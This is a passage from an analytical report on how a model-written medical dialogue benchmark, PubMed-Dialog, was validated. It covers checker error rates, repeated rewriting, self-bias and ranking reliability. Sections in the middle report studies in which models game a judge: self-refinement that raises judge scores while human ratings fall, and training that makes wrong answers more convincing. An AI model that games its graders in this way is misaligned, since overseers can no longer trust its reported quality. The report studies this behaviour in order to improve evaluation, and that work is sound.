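| DIAMONDS | Two models give the same answer | One more attempt, then discard | 584 conversations |
| MDBench | Three answers match the stored one | Discard | About 32% of items |
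| MEDAL | The judge accepts the message | Up to four more attempts, or nine for the opening | 35,927 of 38,400 chats, after a later filter |
| SIN-Bench | A majority of three models approves, with scores of at least 4 | Discard; experts correct the survivors | 490 of about 3,200 items |

PubMed-Dialog's rule is the best of these for coverage. Discarding every dialogue that failed the first round would have lost 19% of its abstracts. At MDBench's survival rate, only about 3,500 dialogues would have remained, and a test set using a tenth of them would have had 350.

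Abstracts with several subgroups, or with a finding that contradicts what GPT-4o learned in training, are more likely to fail than those with a simple positive result, which are easy to turn into faithful dialogues. PubMed has more than enough abstracts to replace the ones that fail, but replacing them with simpler ones makes the benchmark less representative of medical research.

It also makes the benchmark easier. Rewriting avoids some of this by keeping difficult abstracts in the benchmark, but the rewritten dialogue may leave out the difficult part. As in the magnesium example, the safest way to get a 5 is to say less. The team could check how often this happened by comparing the number of claims in the first and final versions of the rewritten dialogues.

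Rules that depend on models agreeing can also discard good questions. In SIN-Bench the experts see only what the jury has approved, so they can't restore a question that it wrongly rejected. MDBench loses any question that GPT-4o can't answer even with the extra material. Still, neither benchmark is easy. GPT-4o answered 60% of MDBench's questions exactly right without that material, and the best model's average score on SIN-Bench was 0.566 out of 1. DIAMONDS is also hard, even for the two models that built it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered only 59.6% of the questions about its standard conversations, and GPT-4o only 45.6%. Checking an item in an easier form than the test uses seems to be a good way to remove errors without removing all the difficulty. PubMed-Dialog has no easier form to check, because its tested models get the same abstract that GPT-4o had.

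The easiest way to compare costs is to count requests to a model, assuming that writing, scoring or rewriting a dialogue takes one request each. On that assumption, PubMed-Dialog took 27,416 requests: 10,930 for first drafts, 13,708 for scoring and 2,778 for rewrites between rounds. If the team had instead discarded every failure and moved on to a new abstract, it would have needed about 12,940 abstracts and about 25,900 requests to get the same 10,519 passing dialogues, given a pass rate of 81.28%. So rewriting didn't save money, and the main reason to do it is to keep the abstracts that are hard to convert.

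Checking every turn costs more. Mendonça and colleagues estimate that their feedback loop quadrupled the number of requests. PubMed-Dialog has about 47,700 answers, so writing and checking each one separately would take at least 95,000 requests, even if every answer passed the first time. That may be affordable at current prices, especially with a small model as the judge.

Human review costs far more than any of this. SIN-Bench cites the cost of its human audit as the reason it is so small. Reading its 490 items two or three times each takes 980 to 1,470 readings, not counting the items that reviewers rejected. Peper and colleagues paid their reviewer $15 an hour. At that rate, reviewing PubMed-Dialog's test set, which might take 410 hours, would cost about $6,000.

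But the test set is only a tenth of PubMed-Dialog, so it could be checked much more strictly than the rest. Rewriting without human review is a reasonable choice for the 80% of dialogues used for training, where variety matters and a few errors do limited harm. For the roughly 1,090 test dialogues, a builder could discard any that still fail after one rewrite, have people correct the rest against their abstracts, and record which kinds of abstract the discarded dialogues came from.

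## What more rounds can and cannot repair

Repeating a check doesn't make it more accurate. In every round, the checker passes some defective dialogues and fails some sound ones, and these mistakes build up.

Let d be the share of defective dialogues among those entering a round, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Then a share da of the dialogues is defective and passes, while a share (1 − d)(1 − r) is sound and passes. The defective share among the accepted dialogues is

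D = da / (da + (1 − d)(1 − r))

Dialogues that fail go back for rewriting. The same formula applies in the next round, where d is now the share of rewrites that are defective.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented rates, that 20% of an initial 10,000 dialogues are defective. The checker accepts 30% of defective dialogues and rejects 5% of sound ones. Rewrites are sound 60% of the time in round 2 but only 40% in round 3, because a dialogue that has failed twice is probably hard to fix.

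| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues checked | 10,000 | 1,800 | 558 | |
| Defective before the check | 2,000 (20%) | 720 (40%) | 335 (60%) | |
| Accepted | 8,200 (82%) | 1,242 (69%) | 312 (56%) | 9,754 (97.5%) |
| Defective among the accepted | 600 (7%) | 216 (17%) | 100 (32%) | 916 (9.4%) |

The loop reduces the number of defective dialogues from 2,000 to 916, provided the builder discards the 246 that never pass. But a builder who reports only that 97.5% of the dialogues passed doesn't tell readers that 916 of those are still defective.

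Each batch of newly accepted dialogues has a larger share of defects than the one before, because the checker's accuracy stays the same while more of the dialogues it checks are defective. If the builder stopped after round 1 and discarded the failures, the collection would be smaller and cleaner, with 8,200 dialogues, 7.3% of them defective. Rounds 2 and 3 add 1,238 sound dialogues and 316 defective ones. If the builder ran more rounds and 40% of rewrites were still sound, about a third of every new batch would be defective, and the defective share of the whole collection would approach 10%.

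Rewriting also makes some sound dialogues defective. The checker wrongly rejects 400 sound dialogues in round 1. If 60% of their rewrites are sound, the other 160 are defective, and 48 of those pass in round 2.

Most of the remaining defective dialogues are the 600 that passed in round 1. The loop never returns to these, so better rewriting can't fix them. Even if every rewrite were perfect, they would still make up 6.0% of the accepted dialogues. Halving the false acceptance rate to 15% would leave fewer defective dialogues (496, or 5.2%), even with the original imperfect rewrites. The overall pass rate would fall from 97.5% to 95.9%, even though the benchmark would be better.

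Pass rates don't determine the real error rates, because all three sets of assumptions below produce exactly the pass rates in the example (82%, 69% and 56%).

| False acceptance | False rejection | Defective first drafts | Sound rewrites in rounds 2 and 3 | Defective among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 18% | 69%, 56% | 0% |
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 60%, 40% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 29% | 42%, 13% | 22.6% |

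PubMed-Dialog's pass rates fell similarly, from 81% to 64% to 44%. These rates are equally consistent with a perfect checker and a poor one, and only a human audit could show which kind was used.

### Starting again instead of rewriting

A builder can also discard a failed dialogue and have the model write new ones from the same abstract until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this method for computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. A model writes programs until one passes a set of tests, which serve as the checker. If the tests miss some errors, more attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but one that passes on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

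Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a single task. Let q be the chance that an attempt passes and P the share of passing attempts that are correct. If the model makes N attempts and submits one that passed, its chance of submitting a correct answer is

P × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches P, which new drafts cannot raise. For an abstract with the round 1 rates from the worked example, P is 92.7%, which is 1 minus the defective share of 7.3%.

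Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to decide whether a program passed, and much larger sets of tests to determine whether it was correct. Among programs that passed, those by weaker models were wrong more often. Some weak models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

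The team then gave each model one point for submitting a correct program and subtracted points for a wrong one that had passed. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models compared. When the penalty was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

There can be an optimal limit on attempts even if the hundredth is as good as the first, because tasks differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training data for mathematics, similarly warns that heavy sampling on very hard problems gives wrong solutions more chances to pass and enter the dataset. In a medical benchmark, the dialogues that pass late would come disproportionately from difficult abstracts.

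Iyengar tested these ideas again on public data and confirmed a related finding, that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. The HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model can still produce the better collection because it makes fewer mistakes. But a builder who replaces GPT-4o with a newer generator can't assume the checker's false acceptance rate will stay the same.

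These results carry over only partly to PubMed-Dialog. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the tests never reject a correct program, and they didn't study rewriting. A rewriter has the failed dialogue and perhaps an explanation of its errors, so it may do better than a model starting from scratch. The limit within each round still applies, because the formula for D holds regardless of how the dialogues were produced.

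A builder could also check the accepted dialogues a second time. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, the second would let through only 180 of the 600 defective dialogues from round 1, though it would also reject 380 sound ones. But Kim and colleagues found that models share many of their mistakes. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lowered that share by a quarter. Whether repeated checking is worthwhile therefore depends on the material, and a builder has to measure its effect.

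### Rewriting until a judge is satisfied

A judge's feedback improves answers, at least the first time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) had a judge model comment on answers to medical questions and the original model revise each answer once. Average scores from a separate grading model rose after revision in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The grader was an OpenAI model, but feedback from a Qwen judge helped more than feedback from another OpenAI model, so grader bias toward OpenAI models doesn't explain the gains.

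Later revisions achieve much less than the first. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) found clear gains from the first round of critique and revision on programming tasks, and much smaller ones from the second. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), nearly all the benefit of revising answers to test questions came in the first step, even when a different model did the revising. Neither paper studied dialogues, but both support the assumption that rewriting helps less in later rounds.

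When a model repeatedly revises a text to satisfy a judge, it may raise the judge's score without improving the text. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this with 23 college application essays. One model played both the author and the judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author revised it, five times in all. Three people rated each version using the same criteria, and none saw more than one version from the same series of revisions.

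With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings. Human raters thought the essays got worse in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed best on grammar and punctuation, which depend less on taste.

The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings when author and judge were given the same number of earlier versions, and the gap widened when both were given three instead of one. When one had more earlier versions than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The same model's scores also stayed close to the human ratings when it judged each essay without the history. This suggests an easy precaution for dialogues, which is to run every check in a new session and give the judge only the abstract and the current version.

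GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and both models are now far behind the best, but the problem has appeared in later work. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) examined 183 clinical notes that had gone through several rounds of revision. A judge model rated 176 of them more complete afterwards, by 17.3 points on average. But in 165 of the 183, the wording had moved further from a reference note that the system was meant to imitate. The judge gave higher scores to notes that listed every fact from the consultation, while the reference notes were more selective. The reduced overlap in wording shows that the judge and the reference notes represented different standards, but it doesn't prove that the revised notes were worse.

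Training against a judge can produce a much larger gap. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model to give answers to school math problems that the model itself would accept as correct. It had no answer key and had to answer without reasoning through the problem first. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which passed an answer only if every judge accepted it, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after.

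PubMed-Dialog's loop doesn't train the generator, but selection alone can have an effect similar to training. When Zhou had a model write 16 programs per task and kept the one its judge preferred, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single program. The share of correct programs rose only from 27% to 29%.

Zhou expresses the difference between the pass rate and the sound share in terms of the two error rates. In the notation used here, this difference is da − (1 − d)r. In the worked example, which holds the false acceptance rate a constant, the pass rate is 2 points too high in round 1, 9 in round 2 and 16 in round 3. If rewriting also makes errors more convincing, a rises and the gap grows further.

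A faithfulness checker can compare each answer with the abstract, whereas Zhou's judges had nothing to compare answers with. The checker's false acceptance rate should therefore rise less, though nobody has measured this for PubMed-Dialog. One of Zhou's remedies might also help here. When the judge had to write its own answer before assessing the given one, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, down from 72% when it was only told to recompute. A checker could similarly answer the user's question from the abstract before assessing the assistant's answer. But Zhou's method requires answers that can be matched exactly, such as numbers. It also backfired with a very small judge that couldn't solve the programming tasks itself.

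False rejections can also persist through repeated checking. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), researchers revised scientific papers over several rounds to address comments from model reviewers. Most of the human-written papers that still had fairly low scores after round 6 were about limitations or risks, although human reviewers had rated them moderately well and a conference had accepted several. If a medical checker is similarly biased against negative findings, it will keep rejecting sound dialogues about treatments that don't work. The generator may then soften the finding until the dialogue passes.

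### What repeated rewriting destroys

Each rewrite can also damage text that was correct. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate 450 short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. One text was a report that a lorry driver had been fined because slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a report that a small car had received compensation after colliding with a large rock, which caused an explosion.

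Translating through French did much less damage than translating through Thai. The worst results came from a chain with four foreign languages and two models. After ten rounds, a judge model rated only about 5% of the facts as still matching the original. Rephrasing within English also lost facts. Strict instructions and a low temperature slowed the loss. At a temperature near zero, the texts changed slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. The models were small and are now old, and no benchmark builder would rewrite a dialogue 100 times.

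Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested much better models on work documents from 52 fields, such as accounting and music notation. A model first edited a document, for example by splitting a list of expenses into separate files by category, and then had to reverse the edit in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without a reference answer. Each of the 19 models went through ten such pairs of edits.

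| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o, which rewrote the PubMed-Dialog dialogues, lost more than half of the documents' content in a single round trip. This almost certainly overstates the risk for dialogues, because the documents were much longer, came with irrelevant files and required extensive restructuring. With documents of roughly 750 words, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content after 20 edits.

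The pattern of the errors may matter more than the averages. The models often reproduced a document almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. These large losses made up at least 80% of the total. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors. If rewriting dialogues follows the same pattern, most rewrites will be harmless and a few will badly damage the dialogue. A later check should catch a missing answer more easily than an altered one.

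For medical abstracts, the most relevant losses are the words that express doubt. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented 195-word news article through 100 steps with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They marked 26 details in advance and repeated the experiment 100 times. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedged phrases, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one step.

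Each model in the chain was told to share the important parts of the message, which encourages it to leave things out, and the article shrank to about 50 words. A rewriter told to fix one claim will probably keep more of the text.

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. Their certainty ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4. The increase among the cautious versions fits with the results of Belem and colleagues, who found that certainty rose over five paraphrases of radiology reports, which are also cautious texts. Most abstracts with a "may" in the conclusion would presumably become more certain too.

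Instructions to be accurate help considerably. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which models were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible", and found that the message drifted from the original faster without that phrase. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) found no such drift when strong models were told to reproduce the content faithfully, though a weak model still distorted it. But faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When the researchers planted a wrong detail halfway through six-step chains with the weak model, the error remained at the end in 83% to 100% of cases. To correct an error, a rewriter needs someone to point it out or a source that reveals it.

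### Showing the rewriter the abstract every time

In the chains described so far, each model received only the latest version of the text. PubMed-Dialog's rewriter presumably also received the abstract each time, since it had to bring the dialogue closer to the abstract, so a detail lost in one rewrite could come back in the next.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a simple model of a chain without a source. If each step preserves a share γ of the original signal, L steps preserve

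γ^L

If each step keeps 90% of the information (γ = 0.9), only 59% is left after five steps. Steps that only pass on the text cannot recover what was lost. When steps consult the abstract, the losses no longer have to compound.

The most direct evidence comes from a study of human summarizers, *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019). It used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* on subjects such as vaccines and nutrition. Crowdworkers shortened each abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, then 500, and eventually 64. In the chains, each person saw only the previous person's summary. In a control group, everyone worked from the original abstract. At the same length, summaries from the chains conveyed the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than those from the control group. Both groups had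 the same length limits, so the difference came from summarizing summaries.

In one chain, an abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. This distinction became less clear as the summaries got shorter, and the last summary contradicted the study.

Language models also seem to benefit from the original. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models that had to work out rules and pass them on in writing to a successor. The researchers compared each statement with the true rules. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the models wrote each summary from the full record. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points when models passed their work from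 one stage of problem-solving to the next.

None of these experiments involved correcting a dialogue. The crowdworkers shortened a text, and the six models described rules they had discovered. A proper test would have a model rewrite the same failed dialogues with and without the abstract, and have people compare the results. It could also have the model write a dialogue from the abstract alone, since seeing a faulty draft may lead it to repeat the mistake.

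Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that when a crowdworker started from the best summary of the previous step, the new summary preserved most kinds of facts at least as well as one written from the original abstract. The main exceptions were the conclusion and the description of the treatment. Starting from the worst summary gave much poorer results. If this also holds for dialogues, a benchmark builder should repair a dialogue that has a single faulty claim, but have the model start again from the abstract if the dialogue has many.

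## What the remaining errors do to benchmark results

Some reference responses are still wrong after several validation rounds. Scoring against them penalizes models that answer correctly and rewards models that make the same mistake as the generator. If even a few percent of items are defective, two models can be ranked in the wrong order.

### How a wrong reference response changes a score

Suppose the scorer compares each answer with the reference response and marks it right or wrong. Let e be the share of items with a wrong reference response, a the share of sound items that a model gets right, and b the share of defective items on which its answer matches the wrong reference response. The observed score is

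(1 − e)a + eb

The table shows two invented models on a test where e is 5%.

| | Accuracy on sound items (a) | Matches with wrong reference responses (b) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.885 |
| Model B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.879 |

Model B does better on the sound items and rarely repeats the generator's mistakes, but it finishes behind model A. For these two models, the order flips once more than 3.8% of the items are defective. In general, model A overtakes model B if

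a_B − a_A < (e / (1 − e)) × (b_A − b_B)

With the same b values, a 5% error share can hide a lead of up to 2.6 points. A 9.4% share, the amount left in the worked example of a three-round loop, can hide a lead of up to 5.2 points.

Adding more items of the same quality doesn't help, because the ranking would still be wrong. A difference of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance on 1,000 items, would be statistically significant on 100,000.

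Errors also lower the score a perfect model would get. On this test it would score 95%, so any model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong reference responses. This matters most when the test is easy and all the strong models score in the nineties.

In a grounded benchmark, the errors may also favor models that don't rely on the abstract. In the invented magnesium dialogue, the reference response wrongly claims that the remaining attacks tend to be shorter. The scorer will mark a model wrong if it reads the abstract and answers that they were no shorter, while a model that guesses from the hopeful tone of the conversation may well answer "shorter" and get credit. Similarly, a model is more likely to match background that the generator added from memory if it also answers from memory.

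The formula also works for word-overlap scores, with a and b as a model's average F1 on the sound and the defective items. But factual correctness has little effect on F1. The wrong reference response in the magnesium dialogue is "Those tend to be shorter with it." The correct answer "Those do not tend to be shorter with it" contains all seven of its words and has an F1 of 0.88, while the equally correct "Those last about as long as before" has an F1 of 0.14. A handful of factual errors will therefore hardly change the average F1 on PubMed-Dialog, although a difference in wording can change it a lot.

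### Models tested on their own benchmarks

Kim and colleagues found that models share many of their mistakes, so b should be highest for the model that wrote the reference responses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call the resulting advantage self-bias and measure it against a human-written benchmark. Because one benchmark may be harder than another, they first divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

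relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on the human-written one

A model that matches the group average on the human-written test has a relative score of 1. If it scores 66% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, its relative score there is 1.1 and its self-bias is 0.1.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote multiple-choice tests and then answered each other's questions. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

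To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one step at a time. When a model supplied only the answer key for human-written math questions, its relative score rose by 0.092. The rise was 0.021 when the model only reworded the questions, and 0.025 when it supplied the questions but OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for a human, reworded and answered them. The three effects add up to more than the total rise, so the team reports each as a share of their sum. Wrong answer keys account for 67% of that sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

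A short proof explains why answer keys matter so much. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y to a certain question. If the model writes the answer key in one session and takes the test in another, the two answers agree with probability Σ p_i(y)², summed over all possible answers. For a group of T models, the average of this probability exceeds the average agreement with a key written by a randomly chosen member of the group by

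(1 / 2T²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose one model answers "shorter" 80% of the time and another 30% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no shorter". On average, they match their own keys 63% of the time and a key from one of the two, chosen at random, 50.5% of the time. The result holds only on average, because a model whose answers vary a lot can match its own key less often than the key of a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

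*SILENCER* reduces self-bias by using several models to generate tests. The models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers and reasoning. An algorithm then merges the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test. Across three subjects and two methods of writing questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The extra steps increased token use by about 30%.

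Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging the tests. In mathematics, pooling topics, rewording questions and reconsidering answer keys lowered it only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests with equal weights then lowered it to 0.022, and applying the weighting lowered it further, to 0.014.

The answer keys improved very little, from 87.7% correct to 89.2% by o3-mini's judgment. About one key in nine was still wrong, yet the benchmark had almost no self-bias. This was presumably because the remaining errors came from different models, so no single model matched many more of them than the others did. In the formula, e hardly changed, but the models' b values moved closer together.

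A simpler precaution is not to test the model that generated the dialogues. For *BeliefShift*, a benchmark of conversations in which users change their minds, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) used a generator from a different model family than any of the seven models they tested. This prevents self-bias in the strict sense, though some of the tested models may still share more of the generator's mistakes than others.

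### When the same model writes the test and grades it

The strongest demonstration of self-bias comes from machine translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. Averaged over the four languages, every model ranked itself first. Claude Opus 4 ranked last on both of the other models' benchmarks.

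To separate the effect of writing the texts from the effect of grading, the team had an independent program score the translations. The models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own texts than on their rivals' texts. When the models also graded the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

Xu and colleagues trace part of the bias to repetitive writing. In languages a model handles poorly, it repeats a few patterns of its own, which it then translates better than other models do. Using only the most varied quarter of each model's texts reduced the bias that came from writing the texts. In a separate test with chatbot prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, while GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high.

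For these figures, the team used no human ranking and treated the average of the other two models' rankings as the truth, though those models have biases of their own.

These results apply only partly to medical dialogues. The models that wrote the *SILENCER* tests had no source text, so they had to work out the answer keys themselves and got about one in eight wrong. GPT-4o wrote PubMed-Dialog from abstracts, so it should have fewer wrong reference responses. Style also matters much more in a test scored by word overlap than in a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter. In dialogues, wrong answers therefore probably account for less of the self-bias and style for more, though nobody has measured either.

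The translation results are reassuring about language, since PubMed-Dialog is in English, but less so about GPT-4o's two roles, writing the dialogues and grading the tested models' answers.

Yuan and colleagues measured self-bias against human-written tests, but they found signs that two of their seven models had trained on the math test and four on the language test. This raised those models' scores on the tests and made their self-bias look smaller than it was.

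### What PubMed-Dialog's own results measure

*Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* reports these F1 scores, as percentages, on the PubMed-Dialog test set. KEDiT is built on Llama 3 8B, which is newer and much larger than BART and KAT-TSLF.

| Model | Trained on PubMed-Dialog | Given the abstract | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEDiT | Yes | Yes | 38.63 |
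| KAT-TSLF | Yes | Yes | 36.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 35.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | Yes | 34.40 |
| BART | Yes | No | 32.30 |
| Llama 3 8B with KnowPrefix-Tuning | Yes | Yes | 29.43 |

A Llama tuned on about 8,700 dialogues by GPT-4o scored higher without the abstract than an untuned Llama did with it. This is an odd result for a test of whether models can use a document. The likely explanation is that the tuned Llama had learned GPT-4o's style, including how long its answers are, how it hedges and how it ends them, whereas the untuned Llama had the facts but no examples of the expected wording.

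The two versions differ in both training and access to the abstract, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate how much the abstract helps. The closest estimate is KEDiT's 2.86-point lead over the tuned Llama. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral and Qwen2.5 as base models, KEDiT led by 2.17 and 2.39 points. These results suggest that the abstract helps, but KEDiT's different training method may explain part of the lead. The comparison doesn't include a Llama tuned in the ordinary way with the abstract in its prompt, which would help separate the two effects.

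The same thing happens with human-written reference responses. On familiar topics in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the tuned Llama scored 20.45 without source text, and the untuned Llama scored 17.07 with Wikipedia passages. A model trained on any collection learns the style of that collection's writers. But the untuned Llama's score was twice as high on PubMed-Dialog, perhaps partly because one language model's default style is closer to another's than to a crowdworker's.

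A model without the abstract also gets a lot of help from the conversation. By the time the user in the liver cancer dialogue asks about overall outcomes, the assistant has already mentioned how ascorbic acid may reduce liver injury. The tuned Llama could answer that the approach "has shown promising results" from the conversation alone.

Computing F1 for the three answers the paper prints for this question shows what raises the score. The reference response has 31 words.

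| Model | Main claim | Words shared with the reference response | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEDiT | Promising in preclinical studies; further trials needed | 9 of 34 | 0.28 |
| KAT-TSLF | Shown to improve overall survival | 5 of 19 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned, no abstract | Promising; can lead to better outcomes | 4 of 20 | 0.16 |

KEDiT's answer should score highest here, but it does so for a poor reason. Four of its nine matching words are in its last sentence, which echoes the unsupported call for further clinical evaluation in GPT-4o's answer. Without that sentence, its F1 would be 0.18, lower than the score of the answer with a made-up survival benefit. KEDiT's answer also includes the word "preclinical", which correctly indicates that the evidence isn't from a clinical trial in patients, but this doesn't raise its score because the word isn't in GPT-4o's answer.

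Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that word-overlap scores can't assess factual correctness, so they also had GPT-4o and graduate students grade the answers. Both ranked KEDiT first for relevance, informativeness and fluency, followed by the tuned Llama and then KAT-TSLF. The modest kappas between the students and GPT-4o mean that they often disagreed about individual answers, but their average scores agreed better. GPT-4o did exaggerate the differences between systems. For informativeness, it put KEDiT 0.40 points ahead of the tuned Llama on the five-point scale, while the students put it 0.20 points ahead.

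KAT-TSLF, which had the abstract, has a higher F1 score than the tuned Llama, which didn't, but GPT-4o and the students both gave the Llama's answers better grades.

The grades don't measure faithfulness either, because GPT-4o's grading prompts contained the conversation and the answers but not the abstract. GPT-4o also picked the better of two answers in a separate exercise, where the prompt listed accuracy as a criterion. But without the abstract, it could judge accuracy only from memory, which is also where it got the unsupported background in the dialogues.

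The paper warns that GPT models, and models trained on text by GPT models, "may exhibit inflated performance" because their language and knowledge resemble the dialogues'. No GPT model was tested, so self-bias in the strict sense didn't affect the published ranking. But five of the six models in the table were trained on GPT-4o's dialogues and the untuned Llama was not, so the warning applies to the comparison between the tuned and untuned Llamas.

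### Testing with the abstract withheld

A better way to measure how much a model uses a source is to test it twice, once with the abstract and once without, and report the difference. Both scores come from the same model, so most of the effect of style cancels out. A model that gains 10 points from the abstract is using it, whatever its total score. Wrong reference responses still reduce this gain somewhat, because when a model reads the abstract, its answers will differ more from them.

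Even with the abstract removed, the assistant's earlier answers in a dialogue still contain much of it. The first question in each conversation therefore gives the cleanest comparison between results with and without the abstract. For later questions, a builder could compare the gain from including the abstract at each position. If the gain shrinks toward the end, earlier turns are revealing the answers.

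The wording of a question can do this too. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had models write questions from documents and then tested other models without the documents. GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so detailed that every model scored close to 100% on them. The generating models were told to make each question understandable on its own, and some included so much detail that the question pointed to the answer. The users' questions in PubMed-Dialog may do the same, since GPT-4o writes them just after reading the findings they ask about.

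Majurski and Matuszek withheld the documents to find out what models had already learned about a field, so in their test a correct answer without the document is a success. In PubMed-Dialog, such an answer would be a reason to remove the item or count it separately, since the item can't show whether a model reads its source. But dropping every such item would leave an unusual selection, mostly surprising results and wrong reference responses.

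### Whether model-written tests rank models as human-written ones do

Most people use a benchmark to choose between models, so how the models rank may matter more to them than the scores. Several teams have checked whether tests written by language models rank models in the same order as tests written by people. The usual measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

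Majurski and Matuszek took passages from twelve existing question collections, including PubMedQA, and had five models write new questions about them. For 13 tested models, the rank correlation between scores on the new and the human-written questions was 0.91 with multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 with open-ended ones, which are closer to the questions in a dialogue. The open-ended correlation was 0.85 when Gemma 3 27B wrote the questions and 0.43 when GPT-4.1, a more capable model, wrote them.

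They also rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from free textbooks and read 120 of the new questions themselves. Nine (7.5%) had a fault in the question or the answer, and the source document didn't fully support 16 of them. Often the generator had added something relevant and correct that the textbook didn't mention, as GPT-4o did in the liver cancer dialogue. The rank correlation with the original benchmark was still 0.83.

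The rebuilt MMLU exams in *YourBench* ranked the models in the same order as the originals but gave lower scores. A reader who relied on the new scores would have underestimated every model but still chosen the best one.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found the opposite change in difficulty. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (about negation) and DROP (about numbers). After many revisions of the prompt, 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions met the original guidelines. Researchers who compared them with the human-written questions, without knowing which were which, slightly preferred the generated ones, but the generated questions were easier for the tested models.

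| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
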